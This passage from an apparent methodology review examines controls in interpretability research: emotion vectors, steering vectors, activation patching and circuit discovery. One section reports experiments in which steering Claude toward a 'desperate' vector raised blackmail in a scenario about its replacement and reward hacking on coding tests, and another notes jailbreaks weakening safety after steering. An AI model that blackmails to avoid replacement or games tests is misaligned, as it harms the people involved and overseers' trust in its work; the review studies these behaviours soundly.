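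The study also lacks a positive control, meaning a feature that researchers already have good reason to trust, so we don't know whether any SAE feature could pass the test. A suitable control might be a feature that responds to a particular place whether a text names it or only describes it. If that feature passed, the finding that no reasoning features did would be much more informative.

A small steering test adds little evidence. Strengthening each of three top candidates in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct lowered the model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The two lowest scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the intervention probably damaged the model's answers in general.

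Even a perfect version of this test would only apply to single features. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the model may represent reasoning through many features together, or in a nonlinear way. Their theorem makes this more plausible, because it predicts that an autoencoder will lose content spread over many directions. A researcher could test for a distributed representation by training a probe on the full activations for all four combinations of reasoning and wording, then testing it on new phrasings.

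### Vectors for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a better-matched set of texts in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. They averaged the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onward. The vector for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average over all the emotions.

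Since every emotion appears with every topic, the topics largely cancel in the subtraction. The team also recorded activations on emotionally neutral texts, found the main directions in which these activations varied, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. The plot that usually goes with an emotion doesn't cancel, however. Stories about desperate people, for example, will tend to include lost jobs, deadlines and drastic decisions, whatever the topic.

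*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) raises the simpler objection that a probe that responds to "I am furious" may have detected anger or only the word "furious". It includes the Anthropic stories among texts that mark emotions with such words, but this seems to be wrong about the names of the emotions themselves. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude write new stories from the original prompt and checked 300 by hand. None contained the name of its emotion or an obvious variant, but synonyms and words such as "tears" could still have contributed to the vectors.

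### Changing only the dose

Sofroniew and colleagues answered the objection that emotion vectors might only track vocabulary by using prompts that differ only in a number. In one prompt, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", *X* ranged from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The activations along the emotion vectors, measured just before the model's reply, changed with the dose.

In another prompt, a user cheerfully reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. The two versions differ by only one digit. In early layers, emotion activations did not clearly differ at that digit. In late layers, activation along the "terrified" vector was higher for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose, most clearly just before the reply.

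A detector of emotion words would score both prompts the same. To tell them apart in this way, the model has to combine the number with the drug and the unit. A vector might instead respond to large numbers, which researchers can check with prompts where a larger number is good news.

The team also tested the reverse case, keeping the emotion word but changing the meaning, by comparing statements about "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion. In early layers, the two produced similar activation at the emotion word. By late layers, activation for the negated version had dropped almost to zero, whereas a detector of emotion words would have responded to both.

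However, the dose changes the danger as well as any fear. A larger dose also makes an urgent warning more appropriate, and the model may be preparing to give one. Separating danger from fear would take a factorial design such as this:

| Dose | Speaker who isn't afraid | Speaker who is afraid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | Feels great and wants more | Keeps checking their pulse and can't sit still |
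| 8,000 mg | Feels great and wants more | Keeps checking their pulse and can't sit still |

The published pair covers only the middle column, where the speaker is never afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore interpret the higher "terrified" activation as the model's assessment of the situation, not as the speaker's emotion. This fits their broad claim that the vectors represent emotion concepts, including situations that would normally provoke the emotion. The pair doesn't support the narrower claim that the model represents fear separately from danger. To support that claim, the vector would have to respond to the speaker's fear when the dose stays the same.

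### Whose emotion the vectors represent

A vector that responds to desperation may represent any speaker's desperation rather than Claude's own. Sofroniew and colleagues examined this with dialogues that varied the emotions of a human and an AI assistant independently. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether that speaker was the human or the assistant. The vectors for the other speaker's emotion pointed in directions nearly unrelated to these. Replacing the two speakers with generic characters gave much the same result, so the team found no emotion vectors specific to the assistant.

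They also looked for a lasting emotional state, which would be present even when a character was hiding an emotion or discussing something else. A probe trained to identify 15 emotions scored between 38.6% and 82.6% on five kinds of held-out dialogue, where guessing would score 6.7%. But on ordinary documents, the probe activated very weakly, and the passages with the highest activations had little emotional content. The team concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of its training data, although its accuracy alone would have looked like good evidence of a lasting emotional state.

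### A stimulus set without emotion words

Keeman's AIPsy-Affect can also be used to test emotion vectors and probes. It contains 192 short scenes that evoke one of eight emotions without naming it, each matched with a neutral scene. In one pair, a father looks through the statements for his daughter's college fund. In the emotional version, his brother has secretly emptied the fund, and in the neutral one, the balance has grown by 4%. The characters, objects and length are nearly the same. Another 48 scenes evoke milder emotion. To test whether a probe is responding only to rich detail, the set also includes 48 vivid descriptions of things such as a lathe cutting brass.

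Keeman checked the scenes with three standard tools. The emotional scenes contained slightly fewer words from a list of emotion words than the neutral scenes did. A list of positive and negative words did separate the two sets, but through words such as "death" and "wrong" rather than names of emotions. A trained classifier also rated the emotional scenes as more emotional, with an average probability of 0.439, compared with 0.236 for the neutral scenes. But it identified the right emotion only 5.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% on texts that contain emotion words.

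The paper introduces the scenes but doesn't use them to test any language model's internals. It cites an earlier study by Keeman that used 96 scenes and their matched neutral versions. In six Llama and Gemma models, probes separated emotional from neutral scenes with an AUROC of 1.000. Probes that had to choose among eight emotions did 1–7% worse on the scenes than on texts with emotion words.

The probes scored perfectly without emotion words, but they may not have detected emotion. The paired scenes also differ in whether something has gone wrong and how much is at stake. The probes reached these scores in early layers, between 9% and 38% of the way through the models, so fairly shallow cues may have been enough. A classifier trained only on the words in the scenes would be a useful baseline, like the one that separated test prompts from user requests in Noël's study. Keeman notes other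 possible confounds, such as dehumanising language in the scenes about loathing. All the scenes also come from one author.

These scenes cover many situations and the dose prompts only a narrow range, but each pair of scenes differs in dozens of words rather than a single digit.

### Where the vectors are most active

Hollowell repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B, an open model without assistant training, using the new stories. The overall arrangement of the vectors was much the same as in Claude. The main axis of variation correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.72, versus 0.81 in Claude). A second axis correlated with ratings of arousal (how energised the emotion is), but only in late layers and with the full set of emotions.

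Some of this arrangement comes directly from vocabulary. Hollowell averaged Gemma's embeddings, the fixed vectors for tokens before any layer processes them, over the same stories. The resulting vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. The correlation with pleasantness was already 0.48, but the correlation with arousal was only 0.18. Sofroniew and colleagues expected simple word embeddings to give a similar arrangement and treated their own result as a sanity check. The dose prompts are better evidence that a model computes something beyond the words.

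Hollowell also ran the emotion vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents and found the tokens on which each one was most active. Of these peaks, 51.5% fell on "structural" tokens, meaning numerals, punctuation, blank space and function words such as "the". For 200 random directions, the figure was 66.0%. The emotion vectors therefore peak on meaningful words more often than random directions do. The comparison doesn't show that those words are about emotion, because Hollowell didn't classify them.

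The peaks are also evidence that the vectors don't simply detect keywords. Across all the emotions, 148 top documents contained the emotion's name, and the vector peaked on that word in only 9 of them. But the vectors for similar emotions were hard to tell apart at their peaks. Eight of ten vectors in the joy family had the same top token, a digit in an anonymised name. Sixteen fear vectors mostly shared the same few passages, and Hollowell says they behave like a single detector of racing hearts.

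A combustion engine patent was among the top passages for both the "desperate" and "surprised" vectors. Such a text could easily count as a false positive under Ma and colleagues' rules. The emotion vectors may therefore look more successful than the reasoning features partly because nobody searched for counterexamples to them in the same way.

The extraction procedure also affects the vectors, so a similar arrangement across models is only meaningful if the same procedure was used for each. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) applied one procedure to twelve models and found that the arrangement of 21 emotions was similar across five model families, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. But when the vectors came from stories the models wrote themselves, changing details such as the number of samples and the token position reduced agreement within the same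 model to about 0.02 to 0.03.

### Steering with emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether adding the vectors changes what Claude does. They asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and calculated a preference score for each activity from the choices. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, a vector's correlation with the scores was a good predictor of the effect of adding it (0.85).

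They then steered the model in situations where it might misbehave. In one, an AI assistant learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It could use the affair for blackmail. The team used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this scenario because the final version recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. In another, the model is asked to write code that passes tests it can't pass legitimately. It can either say so or cheat, which is called reward hacking. The table gives the rates of blackmail and of reward hacking on one coding task, with steering at 5% of the typical activation length.

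| Behaviour | No steering | Toward "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Toward "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Reward hacking | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks, Claude's rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% when it was steered strongly away from the "desperate" vector to about 70% when it was steered strongly toward it. In other tests, steering toward the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors made Claude more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users when it shouldn't. Steering away from them made it harsher.

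Steering probably didn't produce these results just by disrupting the model, since "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects. A simple scale from negative to positive emotion doesn't explain them either, because both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail. The "desperate" vector also doesn't seem to work only by making desperate words more likely, since the model cheated in one steered coding transcript without any visible sign of emotion.

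The plots of the stories are a more serious confound. If desperate characters often break rules, the "desperate" vector may combine a direction for drastic action with one for the emotion, and steering with the vector would add both. A factorial set of stories could separate them by including calm characters who break rules and desperate characters who don't.

### Removing emotion directions from small models

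In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (November 2026), Khan, Ather and colleagues used a stricter control for the size of an intervention. They tested whether two small Qwen2.5 models use emotion directions to judge if a text is positive or negative. They built directions for eight emotions from labelled Reddit comments, then removed the seven-dimensional space that these directions span. On tweets, this lowered accuracy by 9.33 percentage points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one. Removing a random seven-dimensional space lowered it by only 0.78 and 0.46 points.

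That comparison is unfair because activations vary much more along the emotion directions than along random ones. Removing the emotion space deleted 4.66% of the activations' squared length in the smaller model and 8.10% in the larger, while removing a random space deleted only 0.77% and 0.35%. Khan and colleagues therefore removed just enough of the emotion component in each text to match the random removal. This still lowered accuracy on tweets by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than the random removal did. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and none of the effects there remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

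A control that makes an equally large change can still remove different content. The emotion space contained between 41% and 67% of the squared length of a direction for positive versus negative sentiment, depending on the model, the data and the method, so removing that space also removes much of what the models could use to judge sentiment directly. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish a specifically emotional mechanism. A closer control would remove an equally large component that also carries sentiment but doesn't distinguish between emotions of the same kind, such as anger and sadness.

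## Steering a model along a direction

Steering a model along a direction for a concept adds everything the direction contains, including any confounds from the texts used to find it. If the concept then appears in the output, researchers usually conclude that the model itself relies on that direction, but the confounds may have contributed to the result.

### How researchers build steering vectors

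Most steering vectors come from contrasting texts. Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues described in 2023, uses a single pair of prompts, so the result is sensitive to their wording. Contrastive activation addition, from Rimsky and colleagues in 2024, averages over many pairs. In its multiple-choice form, one text in each pair ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the letter of the answer that doesn't. Representation engineering, a broader set of methods from Zou and colleagues in 2023, also contrasts texts to find directions for concepts such as honesty. Some versions use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main direction of variation. That direction has no built-in sign, so the researcher has to decide which end stands for the concept.

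In the steering formula *h* + *αv*, *v* is most commonly the mean activation on prompts that evoke the concept (positive) minus the mean activation on prompts that don't (negative). *AutoLexSteer* uses this difference to steer from one word to another, for example from "treasury" to "bank". In each prompt, the model has to guess a word from clues. The positive clues might be "money, finance, teller, account" and the negative ones "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep the topic the same, so the difference should mostly reflect what distinguishes a bank from a treasury.

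The team added such vectors while Llama-3.1-8B completed sentences, and an AI judge rated from 0 to 2 how clearly each completion moved toward the target word. The average over 15 target words was 1.28 for sentences that already suggested the target, 0.66 for sentences that suggested the original word, and 0.18 for unrelated sentences. The 0.66 is the most informative score, because the context in those sentences favored a different word. The low score on unrelated sentences suggests that the vectors don't simply insert the target everywhere.

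### A vector for age that also changes gender

Side effects are easiest to see in images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) applies the same formula to the part of an image generator that encodes the prompt. If the contrasting prompts describe a young woman and an old man, the resulting "age" vector changes the person's gender as well as their age. Someone who checked only whether the person looked older would miss the change in gender and count the steering as a success.

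Ekin and Gandelsman got a cleaner age vector by using "young person" and "old person" and averaging the activations only over the words that express age. They made both changes at once, so the example doesn't show how much each helped.

The side effect may be much harder to notice in text. A vector can push the model toward an answer label, a style or a particular word, and the output will look right whenever that label, style or word happens to suit the question.

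### A repair that only changed the label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found this problem in a logic test. The model reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got more than 99% of the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

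To fix this, they built a vector from 100 contradictions that the model got right when the prompt included worked examples and 100 that it got wrong without them, subtracting the second set's average activation from the first's. Adding the vector only on contradiction questions raised accuracy to 100%. But all the right answers were "contradiction" and all the wrong ones were "entailment", so the vector could be a preference for one label.

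Yuan and Vlachos tested this by steering on related questions that the model already answered correctly. Accuracy on 500 entailment questions fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 false "contradiction" answers, although better reasoning should not have changed the correct answers. A PCA version of the vector lowered accuracy to 44.2%. In a similar test on MNLI, a collection of more natural sentence pairs, accuracy fell from at least 95% to 35.4%.

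The most convincing control varied when the vector was active. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Steering only at the label produced the full recovery on contradictions, while steering only during the reasoning produced none. In another control, Yuan and Vlachos left the activations alone and added a constant to the model's score for the desired label. This matched the vector's accuracy on the original questions and on three other reasoning tests. Random vectors of the same length didn't change the answers. That control alone would have shown that the vector was specific, but not that it was specific to a label.

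Two other controls are harder to interpret. In the first, Llama's vector was transferred to Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct through a linear mapping between the two models' activations, and it raised Qwen's accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. Yuan and Vlachos infer from this that the two models represent the labels similarly, but a shared direction for contradiction itself might transfer just as well. In the second, they shuffled which examples counted as successes, and the new vector still turned every answer into "contradiction". Shuffling should nearly cancel the difference between the two sets. Because the method rescales every vector to a fixed length, a small leftover imbalance in the labels could still largely determine the vector's direction, but then about half of all shuffles should push toward "entailment".

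The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about steering strength. According to the text, no strength fixed the contradictions without damaging the entailments. The table, however, lists 100% accuracy on the benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and 68.3% at 1.5, the strength used for the main test. If the table is right, a weaker vector would have passed, but it could still have been a label preference. Suppose the model already scores "contradiction" somewhat higher for real contradictions than for entailments, but never high enough to give that answer. Adding a constant of the right size to that score would then correct every error without changing the reasoning.

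Yuan and Vlachos propose three remedies but don't report testing them:

- Balance the labels within the sets of successes and failures.
- Remove the part of the vector that lies along the label directions in the model's output weights.
- Swap the labels in the templates, so that the same logic leads to different labels.

Balancing would be difficult here because it requires wrong answers of "contradiction", and the unsteered model gave only 2 on the 500 entailment questions. Swapping looks more promising because it crosses logic with label in a factorial design. Merely renaming the labels isn't enough. In pilot tests with "Yes" and "No" or "A" and "B", the model still missed every contradiction, and the vector still pointed along the label direction.

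### Correct answers and likely answers

A vector can have the same problem without any fixed label. A model usually already gives correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones, so a "correct minus wrong" vector may just be "likely minus unlikely". Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, separated correctness from likelihood by sorting questions by which answer the model gave the higher probability before steering.

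They added one such vector to Gemma-3-4B on a social bias benchmark and another on a safety benchmark. Steering raised the probability of the correct answer more than that of the wrong one when the model already preferred the correct answer, but steering with the same vector favoured the wrong answer when the model preferred that. This resembles Lu's finding that directions for correctness tend to follow the model's judgement.

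The choice of questions also affected the vector. Yu and colleagues built one vector from questions where the model preferred the correct answer and another from questions where it preferred the wrong one. Both were computed as "correct minus wrong", but in a two-dimensional projection they pointed in roughly opposite directions. The steering experiment covers only one model and measures which answer gained more, not whether the model's final choice changed. Still, it is good evidence that calling a vector "correctness" can be misleading even when every training label is right.

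### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

A direction can also be good at detecting a concept and bad at producing it, or the reverse. Donnelly and colleagues' direction could control how often the model marked chat prompts as tests, but it couldn't predict which ones the model would mark. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports directions that detect a concept well but suppress it when added.

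They studied attention heads, the parallel units within an attention module, in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The five concepts were truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, myopia and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They computed a difference-of-means vector for each head and kept the vectors with an AUROC above 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness. They then steered with one vector at a time and collected, for each combination of model and concept, three vectors with the expected effect and three with the opposite effect. One of the vectors with the opposite effect detected wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

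Torop and colleagues selected the strongest examples, so these results don't show how common inverted vectors are, but a further experiment suggests that such vectors matter in practice. Inference-time intervention, a standard method, steers the heads that best detect a concept, all with the same sign. Torop and colleagues checked each head's effect on later heads and reversed the sign of any vector that made the concept look less present in them. This improved 27 of 30 results, by between 0.9% and 138%.

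The paper doesn't claim to explain why the inversion happens. One possibility is that later parts of the network respond to the head's output by reducing the concept. Whatever the cause, a high AUROC doesn't establish even whether steering along a direction will increase or decrease the concept. Researchers have to measure the effect of steering both ways along the direction before they conclude anything from a good probe about how the model uses it.

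*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined 24 families of concepts and found that steering worked best when the concept was aligned with the model's output weights, which convert activations into scores for the next token. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with these weights, and difference-of-means steering had no effect for them. A failed steering test is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. The result also makes label confounds more worrying, because the directions that steer best are the ones that most directly affect the scores of particular words.

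### Changing the answer without changing the computation

A vector that reliably produces the right behaviour may not recreate what the model normally does. To check for this, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, first trained a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then edited the activation at one written state without changing the text. If the model computes from the edited state, the rules determine what it should write next.

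The model wrote the state that followed from the edit in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the next move was changed, the model's answer changed to match. A simple push toward one answer could not have made the answer follow the move, so the edit changed a state that the model uses.

Shih and colleagues got different results with ordinary steering. They tested function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They added these vectors to prompts with scrambled examples, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish translations. In Llama, the vectors produced 82% of the effect of patching in activations from the correct prompt at every later layer. In Qwen, they produced 54%. But the vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical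 difference between activations on correct and scrambled prompts. When scaled down to that length, they produced less than 2% of the effect.

In Llama, none of the four other directions of the same length came close to the function vector, but in Qwen, three of them did slightly better than it, including the function vector for another task. A random direction reached only 18% in Qwen. When Shih and colleagues reassigned the output labels, the unsteered models followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering did not reverse with it, and part of the effect stayed with the original word.

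### Controls for a steering claim

These failures call for different controls, and none of the controls replaces the others.

| Control | Explanation it tests | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any disturbance of this size has the same effect | The vector pushes a confound |
| A vector from a matched but irrelevant contrast | The effect comes from something both contrasts share | The vector pushes another property found only in its own contrast |
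| Test items where label and concept come apart | The vector pushes an answer label or a word | Another confound still varies with the concept |
| Items that should not change | The vector also changes other behaviour | The side effects appear only on inputs that nobody tested |

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, show why random directions aren't enough. They built vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They built each vector by comparing an instruction to apply that framework with a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. They then steered three models on moral dilemmas, and an AI judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for each framework.

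Asking for one framework in a written instruction raised its score and lowered the other's, by a combined 0.75 to 1 point. But the two steering vectors moved both scores in the same way, and their effects differed by less than the chosen threshold of 1/12 of a point. At the lower steering strength, a fifth to more than half of the paired answers were identical word for word.

The vectors were nearly interchangeable because both contained a request to apply some ethical framework. If *s* is the part they share and *d* is the part that separates them, the Kantian vector is *s* + *d* and the utilitarian one is *s* − *d*. Here *d* made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. Comparing the two vectors with each other can reveal this overlap, but comparing either one with random vectors can't, because a random vector doesn't contain *s*.

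Xu and Sun's vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, pass this test, since each moved answers toward its own tone. For the ethical frameworks, steering along *d* alone at a higher strength produced a quarter to two-fifths of the effect of written instructions. The main experiment used only eight dilemmas, though two further sets gave the same result. A second AI judge reached the same conclusions but agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian scores.

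Large comparisons of steering methods mostly measure whether steering works. On AxBench (Wu et al., 2025), simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and prompting outperformed steering. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, point out that AxBench requires a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge to appear even where it makes no sense. The benchmark checks that the text stays coherent, but not that related behaviour stays the same. A vector that only made words about bridges more likely could score well on it. They also reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight checked coherence or general ability, two checked related behaviour at least partly, and none checked whether related behaviour held up on unusual inputs.

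They then ran all three kinds of check on five steering methods in four models. The steering was meant to reduce overrefusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. It was not meant to change how the model responds to harmful requests. On ordinary harmful requests, safety scores mostly stayed about the same, with changes of −0.10 to +0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the requests came with jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the scores fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of method and model.

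This happened even though Goyal and Daumé had designed the vectors to preserve refusal of harmful requests. In the model whose activations they examined, jailbreaks moved the activations for harmful requests toward those for harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests will then also make it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. The items on which the model's behavior should not change therefore need to include difficult cases as well as ordinary ones.

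## Patching activations between paired prompts

In activation patching, the minimal pair is part of the intervention because the copied activations carry every difference between the two prompts. Changing the pair therefore changes which claim the experiment tests.

### One patch, step by step

Much of the research on patching uses the indirect-object task. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers measure its preference by the logit difference, which is its score (logit) for "Mary" minus its score for "John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5 for the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. A difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, since e^3.5 ≈ 33.

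A patch takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) set out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the original prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. **Altered run.** The researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, and records the logit difference, still computed as "Mary" minus "John".
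3. **Patched run.** The model reads the altered prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its saved output from the clean run. Everything after that component computes as usual.

The effect of the patch is the share of the original preference that it restores:

effect = (patched difference − altered difference) / (clean difference − altered difference)

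If the difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the altered run and −0.7 in the patched run, patching restores 2.8 of the 7-point gap, an effect of 0.4. Repeating this for every head shows which ones have the largest effects.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 then pass information to the end of the sentence, mainly whether the repeated name came first or second. The "name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to attend to the other name and copy it into the prediction. Patching single heads isn't enough to find the whole circuit. When Zhang and Nanda tried it, they detected only one of the three main name movers.

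The direction of the copy matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying from the clean run into the altered run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If the model needs two components together, restoring one of them does nothing, but disrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but disrupting one does nothing. GPT-2 Small has some redundancy of this kind. Backup heads partly take over when a researcher disables a name mover, so a test of necessity will make the name movers look less important than they are.

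### The alteration defines the question

Patching can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses components that respond to political leaders in general or that make the answer a country, because they do the same thing in both runs and copying their activations changes nothing. The model may still need those components to answer "Germany".

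Small changes to the names in the indirect-object task test quite different things. The clean prompt has "Mary and John" and then repeats "John", so the answer is "Mary", the name that appears first.

| Names in the altered prompt | Right answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, then Mary | John, the second name | The answer and its position |
| John and Mary, then John | Mary, the second name | Only the position |
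| John and Mary, then Mary | John, the first name | Only the answer |
| Mary and John, then Alice | None | Whether any name is repeated |

The clean prompt and the first three alterations form a factorial design that crosses the order of the names with which name is repeated. The answer's position depends on the combination of these two factors, so it is an interaction. A researcher who used only the first alteration couldn't tell whether a head carries the answer's name or its position. Supporting the claim that the heads in layers 7 and 8 mainly signal position also requires the second and third alterations.

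Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploring, because these show what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is thought to handle. The researcher then replaces the activations of all components outside the circuit and checks that the model's behaviour stays the same.

### Replacing a word or adding noise

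Some early patching work used only one prompt. To locate the components that recall facts, Meng and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restored activations from the clean run. This avoids the need to write pairs, but it disrupts everything about the subject at once and gives the model an input unlike any real text.

Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", on 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL. They patched the MLPs, the small networks inside the layers. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with the original claim that the model recalls facts in its early and middle MLP layers. With replacement, the peak hardly stood out, and the peak with noise was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they patched at once.

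They also found a sign that noise disrupts the model in unintended ways. In the indirect-object task, one early head normally helps by detecting the repeated name. With noise, it appeared to harm performance, and it largely stopped attending to the earlier copy of the name. Zhang and Nanda didn't conclude that results obtained with noise were wrong. Replacement gave sharper peaks for some arithmetic tasks, and they recommended it because it keeps the altered prompt similar to ordinary input.

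That advice has held up. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda reported that researchers had rarely used noise recently, partly because the model can still recover the answer if the noise is slightly weaker. They recommend paired prompts, altered in several ways when several properties of the task could matter.

### How much a circuit depends on the pair

Newer methods search for circuits automatically. They treat the model as a network of components joined by edges, score each edge by its estimated effect when patched, and keep the highest-scoring edges. To test the circuit, researchers run the clean prompt while holding every edge outside the circuit at its value from the altered prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the difference in output between the two prompts that the circuit preserves. The altered prompt therefore affects both which edges the method selects and how well the circuit scores.

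The wording of the prompts also affects the result. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested the same task with different sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Templates also affected the circuits for the indirect-object task and for comparing numbers. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since a task can have any number of templates. They also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, which other researchers had found to have smaller circuits. In these models, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, so it isn't clear that the circuits for different templates had merged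 into one mechanism.

The contrast texts can matter even more when they aren't matched. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds circuits from SAE features and uses them to steer Gemma-2-2B. It links features in neighbouring layers that are active together and point in similar directions, then keeps the links that are more common in the target texts than in the contrast texts. This method doesn't use patching, but it raises the same question about the choice of contrast. The team kept the target texts fixed and replaced the contrast texts with unrelated web pages.

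For toxic text, the new circuit had an edge overlap of only 0.07 with the original one (edges in both circuits divided by edges in either). Steering with it still reduced the average toxicity score by 0.118, compared with 0.167 for the original. For sycophancy, the new circuit shared no edges with the original, and steering with it had no effect, compared with a reduction of 0.070 for the original. The sycophancy texts were multiple-choice questions, so the comparison with web pages couldn't separate sycophancy from that format. Even with a fresh sample of contrast texts from the same source, steering reduced sycophancy by only 0.014. The choice of contrast texts may have mattered less for toxicity because toxicity is a property of the words themselves, and almost any ordinary text lacks it.

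*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) found much less dependence on the choice of contrast. It studied how protein language models, which read sequences of amino acids instead of words, fill in a missing amino acid when the surrounding segment occurs twice. The model could read the answer from the other copy of the segment, so the altered inputs corrupt that copy. The main version replaces each amino acid in the copy with its most similar alternative. The others shuffle the copy, mask it, or replace half of its amino acids with very dissimilar ones.

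The circuits found with the four alterations shared a core of components, although some were larger than others. A circuit found with one alteration was about as faithful when tested with another. Of the neurons that the team identified with the main alteration, 83.29% reappeared when they shuffled the copy instead. The choice of alteration therefore affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism. This makes sense because all four alterations destroy the same property, the repeat. By contrast, Saadatinia and colleagues' web pages removed the multiple-choice format along with the sycophancy.

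### Many circuits or many mechanisms?

Two circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with a copying task, in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models. For each of four frequency bands and a mixed sample, they ran three searches in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

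The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different edges. But edges found in only one frequency band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands, and swapping internal activations between bands also worked. The edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits, so some of the variation comes from the search. When several routes through a model can do the same job, small differences in the data can determine which route the search keeps.

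As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, disabling components confirmed directly that the two rules relied on different parts, and the same tests then detected the difference. The study doesn't rule out specialisation at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

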